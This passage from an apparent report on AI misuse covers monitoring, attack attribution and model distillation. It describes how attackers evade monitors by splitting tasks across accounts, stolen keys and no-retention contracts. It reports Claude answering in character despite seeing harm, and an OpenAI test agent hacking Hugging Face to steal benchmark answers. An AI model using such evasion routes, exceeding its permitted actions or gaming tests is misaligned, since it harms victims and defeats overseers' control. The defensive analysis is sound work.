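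The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Companion apps are legal and popular, and the harm came from what the studio had told its customers elsewhere. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, including some in which a customer had disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might have caught those exchanges.

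Most of the studio's accounts came from proxy networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often disrupt such accounts. These measures, the fourth layer, can therefore stop an operation like this without anyone understanding what the operation does. They would work less well against a studio that paid for one account under its own name.

Misuse is harder to detect in biology, because even someone who knows exactly what a researcher is doing may not be able to say whether it is misuse. The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's report describes five cases of such dual-use research, all involving working scientists, and doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

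The classifiers did well on the work they were designed to stop. They blocked a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and they limited a bird flu researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. They did little to hinder the other three cases. In one, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to write, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because it focused on weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

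The last two cases involved redesigning venoms and toxins, mostly to develop medicines. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports to a national research programme. That is suspicious, but it could be ordinary secrecy about unpublished work. The most useful evidence in the five cases came from outside the science: a military institute named in an application, a randomly generated email address, or traffic disguised to look American. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably separate good from bad intent in this kind of research, and that providers also need to know who the researcher is.

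### Tests of tasks split across requests and accounts

Researchers have started to measure how well monitoring works when someone divides a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers an attacker who has a weak model without safeguards and an account with a strong, protected one. The strong model answers only the innocent parts, and the weak one combines the answers. One of the paper's examples involves cover letters and answers to interview questions. The Star reports that North Korean operatives used Claude to hold down fraudulent remote jobs at technology companies, and nothing in a request for help with a cover letter would reveal such fraud.

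The benchmark's main argument is that no detector can recognise this kind of misuse from individual prompts, so a provider must track users' past requests. Another is that earlier tests were flawed because their tasks were so easy that a weak model could do them alone. Blocking the strong model in such a test proves little, because the attacker doesn't need it.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that follows activity across many conversations. The tests hid hacking-competition exercises, standing in for real attacks, among 100 times as many innocent conversations. The new monitor caught 85.0 percent of the attacks, compared with 68.3 percent for a standard monitor that judged each conversation separately. It also caught them earlier. The study measured delay as the number of harmful steps before detection, which fell from 37.2 to 25.4.

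The improvement came with a false-alarm rate of 4.30 percent, so the monitor refused something in about one innocent conversation in 23. The standard monitor had a false-alarm rate of 9.01 percent when it caught as many attacks. On a service with 10 million sessions a day, the lower rate would still interrupt about 430,000 sessions daily. Malicious sessions are about a thousand times rarer in the worked example than in the test, so a far smaller share of the alarms would be correct. A provider could use this monitor to choose which sessions to review more closely, but it would be a very poor basis for bans.

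The study also counts an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it. Aur0ra's hackers carried on after several refusals, so by this standard a monitor would have counted as catching them without protecting any company. The study concludes that this kind of monitoring helps but doesn't solve the problem.

Monitoring across conversations also depends on knowing which ones belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attackers who use accounts with nothing visible in common. It compares identical clusters of similar requests, sent either by one group that pools the answers or by several people who have never met. If the traffic is the same in both cases, no monitor can tell them apart from the traffic alone, so the provider has to either let the group through or wrongly accuse the strangers.

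Real attackers are rarely that careful. They reuse instructions, pay with the same cards and copy their tools from one account to another, and Anthropic's cases include many such mistakes. The result describes a limit that a patient, well-funded attacker could approach. It also means that a provider gains more from making separate identities harder to obtain than from continually refining how it analyzes the text.

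### When the provider keeps no data

Under some customers' contracts, the provider deletes their requests and the model's answers instead of storing them. A hospital or a law firm may have good reasons to insist on this. Classifiers and probes can still act on a request while the model processes it, but nobody can review it afterwards. Session review, comparisons between accounts and human investigation lose most of their material, although the provider should still know who the customer is and how much they use the service.

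The virology platform used one of these arrangements to hide its users' requests. Anthropic learned the platform's purpose partly because the platform's developers also used Claude through resold and fake accounts that the arrangement didn't cover. After the bans, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through business partners with no-retention contracts.

In the worked example, the first detector can still run under such a contract, but the second stage can't, because it depends on stored history. The provider gets 95 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones, with no second stage to separate them. It can refuse all of these requests, which would anger the customers who pay for privacy, or let most of them through. Anthropic now argues that access to advanced biological capabilities should require at least some data retention. A milder option would be to store only the sessions that a classifier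 flags, for a short time and under strict access rules. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, 999 out of every 1,000 innocent sessions would stay private.

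## Establishing who is behind an agent

A provider that has detected an attack knows what the agent did, but may not know who directed it. Investigators use the term "attribution" for finding out who did. For an agent, this involves identifying which model acted, which account directed it, which person held the account, and who that person worked for. Different organisations hold the evidence for each.

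| Question | Typical evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model acted? | Requests and outputs that match the attack, model names in the agent's logs | The provider, or anyone who recovers the attacker's server |
| Which account directed it? | API keys, login records, network addresses | The provider, or a reseller if the attacker came through one |
| Which person held the account? | Payments, phone numbers, reused nicknames, personal details typed into the model | The provider, the reseller, payment companies, the host of the attacker's cloud servers |
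| For whom did the person work? | Choice of targets, who received the stolen data, wages, intercepted messages | Mostly governments, though victims know what the attacker took |

Victims usually have the least evidence of who is behind an agent. In an October 2025 report, the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group believed to be linked to China was using language models, according to the technology news site The Stack. Volexity based this on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions, and warned that no single clue could prove it. Such clues also don't show which model the group used.

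A provider can normally identify the model and the account from its own records, but if the account belongs to a reseller, those records may identify only the reseller. Cloud hosts can sometimes help identify the user. One ShinyHunters affiliate ran its search for exposed keys on ten Amazon cloud servers, so Amazon may have billing details that Anthropic lacks.

Investigators don't have to answer the questions in order. An intelligence agency may know that a group works for a foreign government without being able to name any of its members. Conversely, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but couldn't establish which customers had paid for the articles.

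### Three attributions and their grounds

Three cyber operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report show how uneven the answers can be. Anthropic identified the model as Claude in all three from its own records. The grades below apply only to the evidence that Anthropic and others have made public, and Anthropic may have more.

| Operation | Account | Person | Employer or sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
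| GTG-20006, espionage against Ukraine and Europe | Strong | Weak | Fairly strong for the Russian state, moderate for a particular agency |
| GTG-10007, the team with two students | Strong | Specific, but with little published evidence | Unknown |
| GTG-50029, the hacktivist | Strong, but the keys belonged to other people | Weak | Unknown |

For GTG-20006, Anthropic says only that its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Anthropic identifies one operator as a Russian speaker who used the nickname JackPoterz. The stronger evidence comes from Microsoft (2026), which had investigated a campaign that hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to steal guests' logins and infect their devices. Microsoft attributed the campaign to a group it considers part of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to the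 SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The link between the Claude accounts and the hotel campaign looks solid. Anthropic says GTG-20006 used the method Microsoft described. Anthropic also lists CloudSyncSvc among the group's malware, and Microsoft found malware disguised as a "Cloud Sync Service".

The hotel campaign's link to Midnight Blizzard is weaker because it rests on resemblance. Microsoft points to similar victims, a similar way of copying email, and the same trick of getting people to approve the attacker's login on a genuine Microsoft page. The security firm ReliaQuest, which reported on part of the campaign a week earlier, saw a resemblance to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. According to SecurityBrief Asia, ReliaQuest declined to name a culprit because it had found similar tactics but no shared infrastructure. Microsoft noticed some of the same similarities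 but still attributed the campaign to Midnight Blizzard.

Both candidates work for the Russian state, and the targets fit either of them. The disagreement therefore only slightly weakens the claim that Russia was responsible, but it makes the particular agency less certain. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its agreement with Anthropic should count for less than two findings reached separately.

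Anthropic places the operators of GTG-10007 in Changsha, Hunan province, and says that two were studying at a university's school of computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned any of this. The operators may have discussed their studies and job applications with Claude.

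Anthropic calls the operation espionage but doesn't identify a client. The material the team collected on foreign targets matched the Chinese state's intelligence interests. But the team's hands-on break-ins were all in China, which would be odd if its main job were foreign espionage. The students could have been working for a contractor, looking for something to sell, or building experience for a job. An internship isn't evidence that the company knew about the attacks.

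GTG-50029 is the hardest of the three to identify because the hacktivist used stolen API keys. The hacktivist's software switched between them so that its requests blended in with those of the real owners. An investigator who looked only at the account holder would have blamed a victim. Anthropic published network addresses and web domains that the hacktivist used and describes the person as French-speaking, but it gives no name or country and doesn't explain how it knows that only one person was involved.

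The political motive is easier to infer from the targets and the search site, but a government could run the same campaign and present it as the work of an angry citizen. No published evidence suggests that one did or rules it out.

The September report's strongest evidence about who employed an account's users concerns three Iranian propaganda operations. The people running them used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Their documents carried official branding, and Anthropic checked some of their roles against public sources. Account misuse can produce this sort of evidence because people explain their work to a model to get useful help.

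### Why skill no longer separates states from individuals

Investigators used to treat skill as a clue to who was behind an attack. Writing custom malware and finding undisclosed software flaws took a trained team months, so their use suggested a government or a large criminal group. Teams also reused their tools, so researchers could recognise a group by its code. Anthropic now says sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, since an agent can do much of this work for anyone.

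A hypothetical example shows how much agents could weaken skill as a clue that a state is behind an attack. Suppose there are ten individual hackers for every state group, all carrying out the same number of operations, and that 60 percent of state operations but only 2 percent of individuals' operations reach a certain level of skill. A skilled attack then has a 75 percent chance of coming from a state. If agents raise those shares to 80 percent for states and 40 percent for individuals, the chance falls to about 17 percent, even though states have also improved.

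Code has become less useful for identifying attackers for similar reasons. GTG-20006's agents rewrote the group's malware whenever a security product detected it, so two samples from the same group may have less in common than before. Code from unrelated groups can also look alike if they download the same public attack framework.

Anthropic suggests that intent now distinguishes states from other attackers better than skill does. This seems right for a group that spends months reading diplomats' email, but investigators have to infer intent mostly from the choice of targets. That works poorly when the targets suggest different motives, as they do for GTG-10007. An attacker can also mislead investigators by adding a few targets, which agents let them do with little extra effort.

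Investigators can still use evidence that an agent can't easily alter for its user, such as who paid for the servers, where the stolen data went and what mistakes the operators made. Companies and governments have to get much of this evidence from each other.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic said that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group but published no evidence for this. It also left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations would need to check whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that these might include the attacker's tools or the addresses of its computers.

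Several security researchers objected to the report's lack of detail. The Stack quotes djnn, an offensive security specialist, who found none of the usual contents of a threat report, such as domain names, file fingerprints and the names of tools. Another researcher, Kostas T, complained that there was not even an "attribution hint". CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who thought the report gave defenders no intelligence they could act on. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but wanted details such as prompts, code samples and failures.

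Others doubted that a Chinese state group would behave this way. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a state group would build something private and suggested that the attackers wanted people to notice them. This objection looks weaker after GTG-20006, whose operators also used an American model for what appears to be state espionage. They may have wanted the best agent available and accepted the risk.

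Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop some of the missing evidence for the attribution. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that Anthropic couldn't reveal, and that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories.

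Shared infrastructure would be the strongest of this evidence, but outsiders can't assess it without knowing which servers overlapped. The working hours are much weaker evidence. Employees of a private company also work from nine to six, several other countries share China's time zone, and an attacker who wants to look Chinese can take Chinese holidays off. The hours make a lone hobbyist less likely but don't show who employed the attackers.

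The September 2026 report largely addresses the complaint about indicators. For five of its six named cyber operations, Anthropic published traces such as network addresses, web domains and Telegram group numbers, and it named some of the malware. The report includes no such list for GTG-10007, although it is the only one of the six that Anthropic connects to China.

Indicators mainly help defenders find out whether they were attacked. They help with attribution only if someone can match them to another case, for example by finding one of the addresses in an earlier Midnight Blizzard intrusion. The 2026 report doesn't include much more of the reasoning that links the traces to a culprit. It also calls the November 2025 campaign the work of a "suspected" state-sponsored group, which is more cautious than the original description.

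### What Hugging Face could see

A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was an unusually good test of what a victim can learn without a provider's help. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, and its own AI tools had helped it detect and reconstruct the attack. It still didn't know which model the agent ran on, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

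Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. A later technical report by OpenAI and the forensic timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) give the dates.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 to 13 | The agent carries out the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later recovers |
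| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring software raises an alert about unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly identifies its models |

Stolen credentials linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. It's not clear when Hugging Face noticed the server name, but the name alone could have meant that the attacker had also broken into OpenAI.

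Hugging Face learned a lot about the attack from the agent's 17,000 actions, but little about where it came from. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests, and Hugging Face later concluded that the agent had been trying to steal the answers. But many companies and researchers use such tests, so this motive alone wasn't enough to identify OpenAI as the source.

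OpenAI held the decisive records but didn't know it, and called Hugging Face on 17 July as a possible victim. A provider can answer the question about the model only if it recognises the attack in its logs, and this is much easier once the victim has published some details. This is a good argument for a shared channel through which a victim could send addresses and stolen credentials to every major provider on the first day.

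Hugging Face was also fortunate that the model belonged to a company willing to come forward. If criminals had been running an open-weight model on their own servers, Hugging Face would have had no provider to contact. Safeguards on hosted models hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it had to use an open-weight model instead.

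The usual questions are also based on the assumption that a person directed the account. In this case, OpenAI started the tests, but nobody there told the models to attack Hugging Face. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors hadn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Intent would probably be a serious obstacle to such a charge, since OpenAI says it didn't intend the models' actions.

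Schneier on Security suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. People could easily blame a government for an attack by an unidentified agent before anyone knows whether a person ordered it. In this case, waiting a few days was enough to avoid that mistake.

### After a theft

Each request an attacker makes through an account gives the laboratory more evidence about the attacker's language, working hours, targets or plans, and a careless remark months later can reveal the attacker's employer. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the laboratory receives no further evidence, so it has to identify the thief from evidence of the intrusion.

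If an insider stole the model weights, access records may be enough to identify the thief, since they could narrow the search to a few people. An outside attacker who used stolen passwords and rented servers is much harder to identify. RAND has warned that intrusions can go undetected, so a laboratory might not discover the theft until two years later, when many of the relevant logs may no longer exist. The laboratory has to fund access records before a theft, whereas a provider can often start investigating an account more closely while the misuse is still going on.

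Later attacks with the stolen model probably won't help much to identify the thief either. A victim might recover thousands of the agent's actions, as Hugging Face did, and still be unable to tell which model produced them. The laboratory might recognise some of its model's typical behaviour, but the thief could have trained the model further or connected it to different tools. Even a confident match would show only that someone was using the stolen copy, and that person might have bought it from the thief.

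Investigating account misuse can help identify who stole a model's weights, provided laboratories share what they find. If the thief used a rival laboratory's agent for the break-in, that laboratory may have records of the account, the commands and perhaps the operator's own description of the job.

### What attribution buys

Attribution can make bans last longer, because a provider that knows the person or organisation behind an account can look for their other accounts and refuse new ones. The provider doesn't always need a real name. After banning the operator in Bangladesh who had rotated through 29 accounts, Anthropic expected them to return and built detectors for the operation's distinctive behaviour.

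A provider can warn victims without knowing who held the account, because the agent's requests usually show which organisations it has attacked. Attribution makes the warning more useful by suggesting what the attacker wants. A company facing an extortion gang should prepare for a ransom demand, while one facing a spy should look for an intruder trying to stay hidden in its systems. Attribution can also turn a private warning into a public one. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, relayed an April 2026 advisory in which British and American agencies named the hacking group APT28 and described how it was hijacking internet routers.

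Prosecutors need to identify a particular person with evidence that will stand up in court, which is a much higher standard than a threat report has to meet. They also need to be able to reach the suspect. American prosecutors could probably do little about two students in Changsha beyond charging them publicly, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Sanctions can work without an arrest and can target an organisation, but the government imposing them will want good evidence of who was in charge. A provider can supply records for either, but it can't prosecute anyone or impose sanctions itself.

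A provider can ban an account without knowing who is behind it when the requests clearly show an attack. Copying a hospital's patient records breaks the provider's rules whether the account's owner is a spy, a teenager or a criminal. If a key was stolen, the provider needs to establish only that the user isn't the owner, so that it can cancel the key without punishing the customer.

Investigators may learn more about who is behind an account by watching it than by closing it, but the attack continues while they watch. At the hacktivist's pace, a week of observation would have meant three or four more victims. Anthropic avoided some of this harm with GTG-1002 by banning accounts before it had finished investigating.

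## Copying a model's abilities through its public service

When a provider bans an account, the owner can't send any more requests but keeps every answer the model has already given. This matters most in distillation, where the attacker wants the answers as training data for another model. Developers call the model being trained the "student" and the model providing the answers the "teacher".

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. She also said that academics often distil companies' models for research, which she called largely accepted (Toner, 2026). The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use, usually through fraudulent accounts.

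### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer chooses tasks, such as thousands of programming problems, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. The developer then throws out bad answers, such as code that fails its tests, and trains the student on the rest. The student reads each task and tries to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. Whenever the prediction is wrong, training adjusts the student's weights slightly. After enough examples, the student can give answers similar to the teacher's on tasks that neither model has seen.

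The original 2015 distillation method trained a student model to match the probabilities the teacher model assigned to every possible next token, which gave the student more to learn from than text alone. The researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that providers don't reveal those probabilities through their APIs. Outsiders therefore have to train on just the text.

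The most useful text for training the student is the teacher's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its final answer. A trace shows every step of the solution, while the answer to a maths problem may be a single number, from which the student can learn very little about how to solve the next problem.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training on questions and answers alone with training on traces from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. It used a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved 0.76 percent of them before training, 3.43 percent after training on questions and answers, and between 52 and 55 percent after training on traces. Part of that last gain may come from learning to write out any working at all. On MATH, a harder set, answers alone raised the model's score from 1 to 11 percent, and traces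 raised it to only 12 to 16 percent.

Training on a teacher model's reasoning traces also improves agents. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's complete records completed 41.5 percent of a benchmark's website tasks, compared with 33.6 percent for one trained without the reasoning. Cutting each piece of reasoning off at 250 characters lowered the score further, to 26.8 percent, perhaps because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through.

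### A copy made through accounts

Like someone who steals weights, a distiller wants a model it can run on its own servers, but it gets one through accounts on the public service.

Most protections against weight theft are irrelevant to this kind of copying. Two-person approval and isolated hardware don't stop a server from answering customers, and a cap on outgoing data has to let the answers through. Safeguards against misuse are also poorly suited to it, because a request to fix a bug is harmless whether the customer uses the answer in a product or a training set.

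American export controls have a similar gap. They can restrict chips and foreign access to software, but Kevin Wolf, a former senior official responsible for them, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model".

A distiller gets less than someone who steals the weights, because the student model only approximates the teacher. The distiller also needs chips, engineers and a partly trained model of its own, which an AI company has and a criminal gang doesn't. The provider has a chance to intervene while the distiller is collecting answers, but not once a thief has taken the weights.

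### What the companies and agencies reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In a memo to a House committee that month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of similar attacks, according to Mahmood's written testimony.

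The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much larger. The daily averages below are the totals divided by the length of each period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
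| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

In an earlier letter, Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to Alibaba, nearly 29 million between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The campaign may have grown sharply in July, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to it later. At the peak rate, Alibaba could have made 29 million exchanges in ten days.

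Not all these exchanges produced training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. They saved some of the answers for training. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought they were asking Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance records of a particular person, but the request went to an American company. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected.

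On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and "not merely a supplement".

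Some details in the advisory's lists of distilled models are doubtful. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither came out until later in 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can run without an account. These errors are a reason not to rely on the lists, but they don't undermine the main accusation, which Anthropic's records support for most of the companies.

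The most disputed claim is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. When American officials made the same accusation in July, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusations "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

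Two weeks is enough to collect a lot of answers and perhaps add a last round of training, but not much more. Anthropic's September report doesn't support the Fable claim either. It describes Moonshot as mostly using Opus, and the only distillation of Fable it mentions is an attempt that Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may have had other evidence. But if Moonshot distilled Opus for months before the launch, Kimi K3 could have benefited from Claude without Fable.

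China rejected the advisory the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions. China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) reported that Mao credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

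China's Ministry of Commerce had replied more fully to the July accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It argued that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The claim about American companies would show a double standard if true, but distilling an open-weight model doesn't usually require thousands of false accounts.

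### What 151 million exchanges cost

If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output, the total would be 302 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, that would cost about $7.6 million. At four bytes per token, the text would fill about 1.2 TB, slightly more than a 4-bit copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier theft calculations.

Both the length and the price are assumptions, and 2,000 tokens may be far too low. Lambert used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange to estimate the size of the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February. At those lengths, Alibaba's output would cost between $38 million and $94 million. Input would add about $20 million if each request contained 27,000 tokens, the average in Artificial Analysis's tests of coding agents, and input cost $5 per million tokens.

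Alibaba probably paid much less. The NSA, CISA and the FBI found that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The resellers' largest discount, 97 percent, would reduce the $7.6 million to about $230,000.

If a leading model costs $300 million to develop, which fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimate, buying the output at full price would cost between 2.5 and 31 percent of that. But the distiller doesn't save the rest, because it still has to pay for the student's earlier training and a lot of work afterwards.

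DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is a poor comparison for the same reason. The agencies call that figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data, which they don't estimate.

### How close the student gets

The small student model in *The Distillation Game* solved about half of the school maths problems, while frontier models solve nearly all of them. A large laboratory would start with a much stronger student and use far more data, so it should get better results, but published experiments on small models can't show how much better.

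A student model can overtake its teachers, because it can learn from several of them and then improve through its own practice. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was therefore wrong to infer that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" from the fact that they distil American models. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from unreleased versions of Opus. He thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass the American frontier through distillation, but he doesn't rule it out.

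The more important disagreement is over how much of Chinese laboratories' progress comes from distillation. Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the effect "has been oversold" because training on another model's answers mostly gives the student model a first grasp of a type of task. The large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many problems and learns from automatic checks of its attempts. Another model's answers are a poor substitute for those attempts because they don't show the student which of its own habits work.

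Beren's best evidence is an early experiment in which DeepSeek trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without starting from example traces. The result was less efficient and slightly odd, but it worked.

Lambert reached a similar conclusion in August, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. A student model needs good answers to something like a million prompts for its first round of training, and the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. After that round, the developer still has a huge amount of work to do before the student approaches Kimi K3. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more to a model's final performance. Distillation probably helps most when a laboratory moves into a subject where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics.

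Anthropic, by contrast, found in its own experiments that distillation can significantly improve a model's coding, reasoning and agent work with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It hasn't published the size of those gains.

Some 2026 evidence also weakens the sceptics' argument. In February, Lambert could reasonably dismiss DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter, but by July DeepSeek was making more than that every five hours. Beren says the real bottleneck in reinforcement learning is building varied practice tasks and reliable checks. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its practice environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks and judge other models' outputs. Accounts may therefore help companies build the tasks and checks that distilled answers can't replace, although Lambert doubts that judging with other companies' models helps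 much.

Everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and wants tighter restrictions, while Beren's company distils models itself and Lambert helps build open ones. The amount of effort Alibaba put in suggests that it found Claude's data useful, but not necessarily essential, since Claude may just have been the cheapest source.

The best test would be to cut off access and see whether the companies' models improved more slowly. Interconnected, a technology blog, predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. That seems more likely than a collapse or no effect.

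### Abilities spread without the safeguards

Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. This makes sense if distillation improves the model's general reasoning, which also helps with those tasks. The original model's safeguards don't transfer, and a distiller can remove any refusals from the training data.

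Anthropic gave no figures for this finding, but it fits an earlier experiment that the company's researchers helped run. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open-weight model on harmless answers from a protected model closed about 40 percent of the gap in ability between the two in one dangerous field.

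A White House memo in April also warned about the loss of safeguards, though different ones. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was concerned about safeguards meant to keep a model's answers politically neutral and truthful. For the security of a frontier model, it matters much more whether the developer of the student model adds its own protections against misuse for weapons and hacking, and whether it then publishes the weights.

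To prevent this harm, a provider therefore has to notice when someone is collecting answers about ordinary subjects on a very large scale, because blocking questions about biology isn't enough.

### Defences and what they cost honest customers

The simplest defence is to limit how many requests each account can make. At its peak, Alibaba made about 860 exchanges per account per day, or roughly one every 100 seconds. That rate is unusual for a person but normal for an agent, which can make 200 requests in a single long coding session. A limit of 100 requests a day would have stopped an honest developer's agent halfway through such a session. It would also have forced Alibaba to find 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to keep up the same volume, but the February disclosure already involved 24,000 accounts.

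A limit on requests per account would not have stopped one of Moonshot's operations. The company sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day.

The agencies also recommend looking for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance or a personal subscription with the traffic of a large business. But a small company that moves its product to a new model in one afternoon can show similar patterns.

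Hiding the reasoning makes each answer less useful to a distiller. Claude now shows a summary instead, and the web-agent study suggests this should help. The student's success rate in that study was only 24.4 percent when its teacher thought for longer but apparently wrote down less of its reasoning. *The Distillation Game* found, however, that students still learned a fair amount from summaries. Hiding the reasoning also means that honest customers lose a way to check how a model reached its answer, and researchers lose material to study. Lambert notes that early work on reasoning had relied on Gemini's traces before Google hid them.

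With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also restricted how new API accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation, to protect the hidden reasoning. This could inconvenience developers who edit long conversations to save money.

A more aggressive defence is to make the answers bad training data for other models. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) had a teacher model write good reasoning and then rewrite it to be less useful to a student model. Students trained on the rewritten version did worse. Asking the teacher for flawed reasoning from the start barely helped, since students stayed within 3 percent of their normal accuracy.

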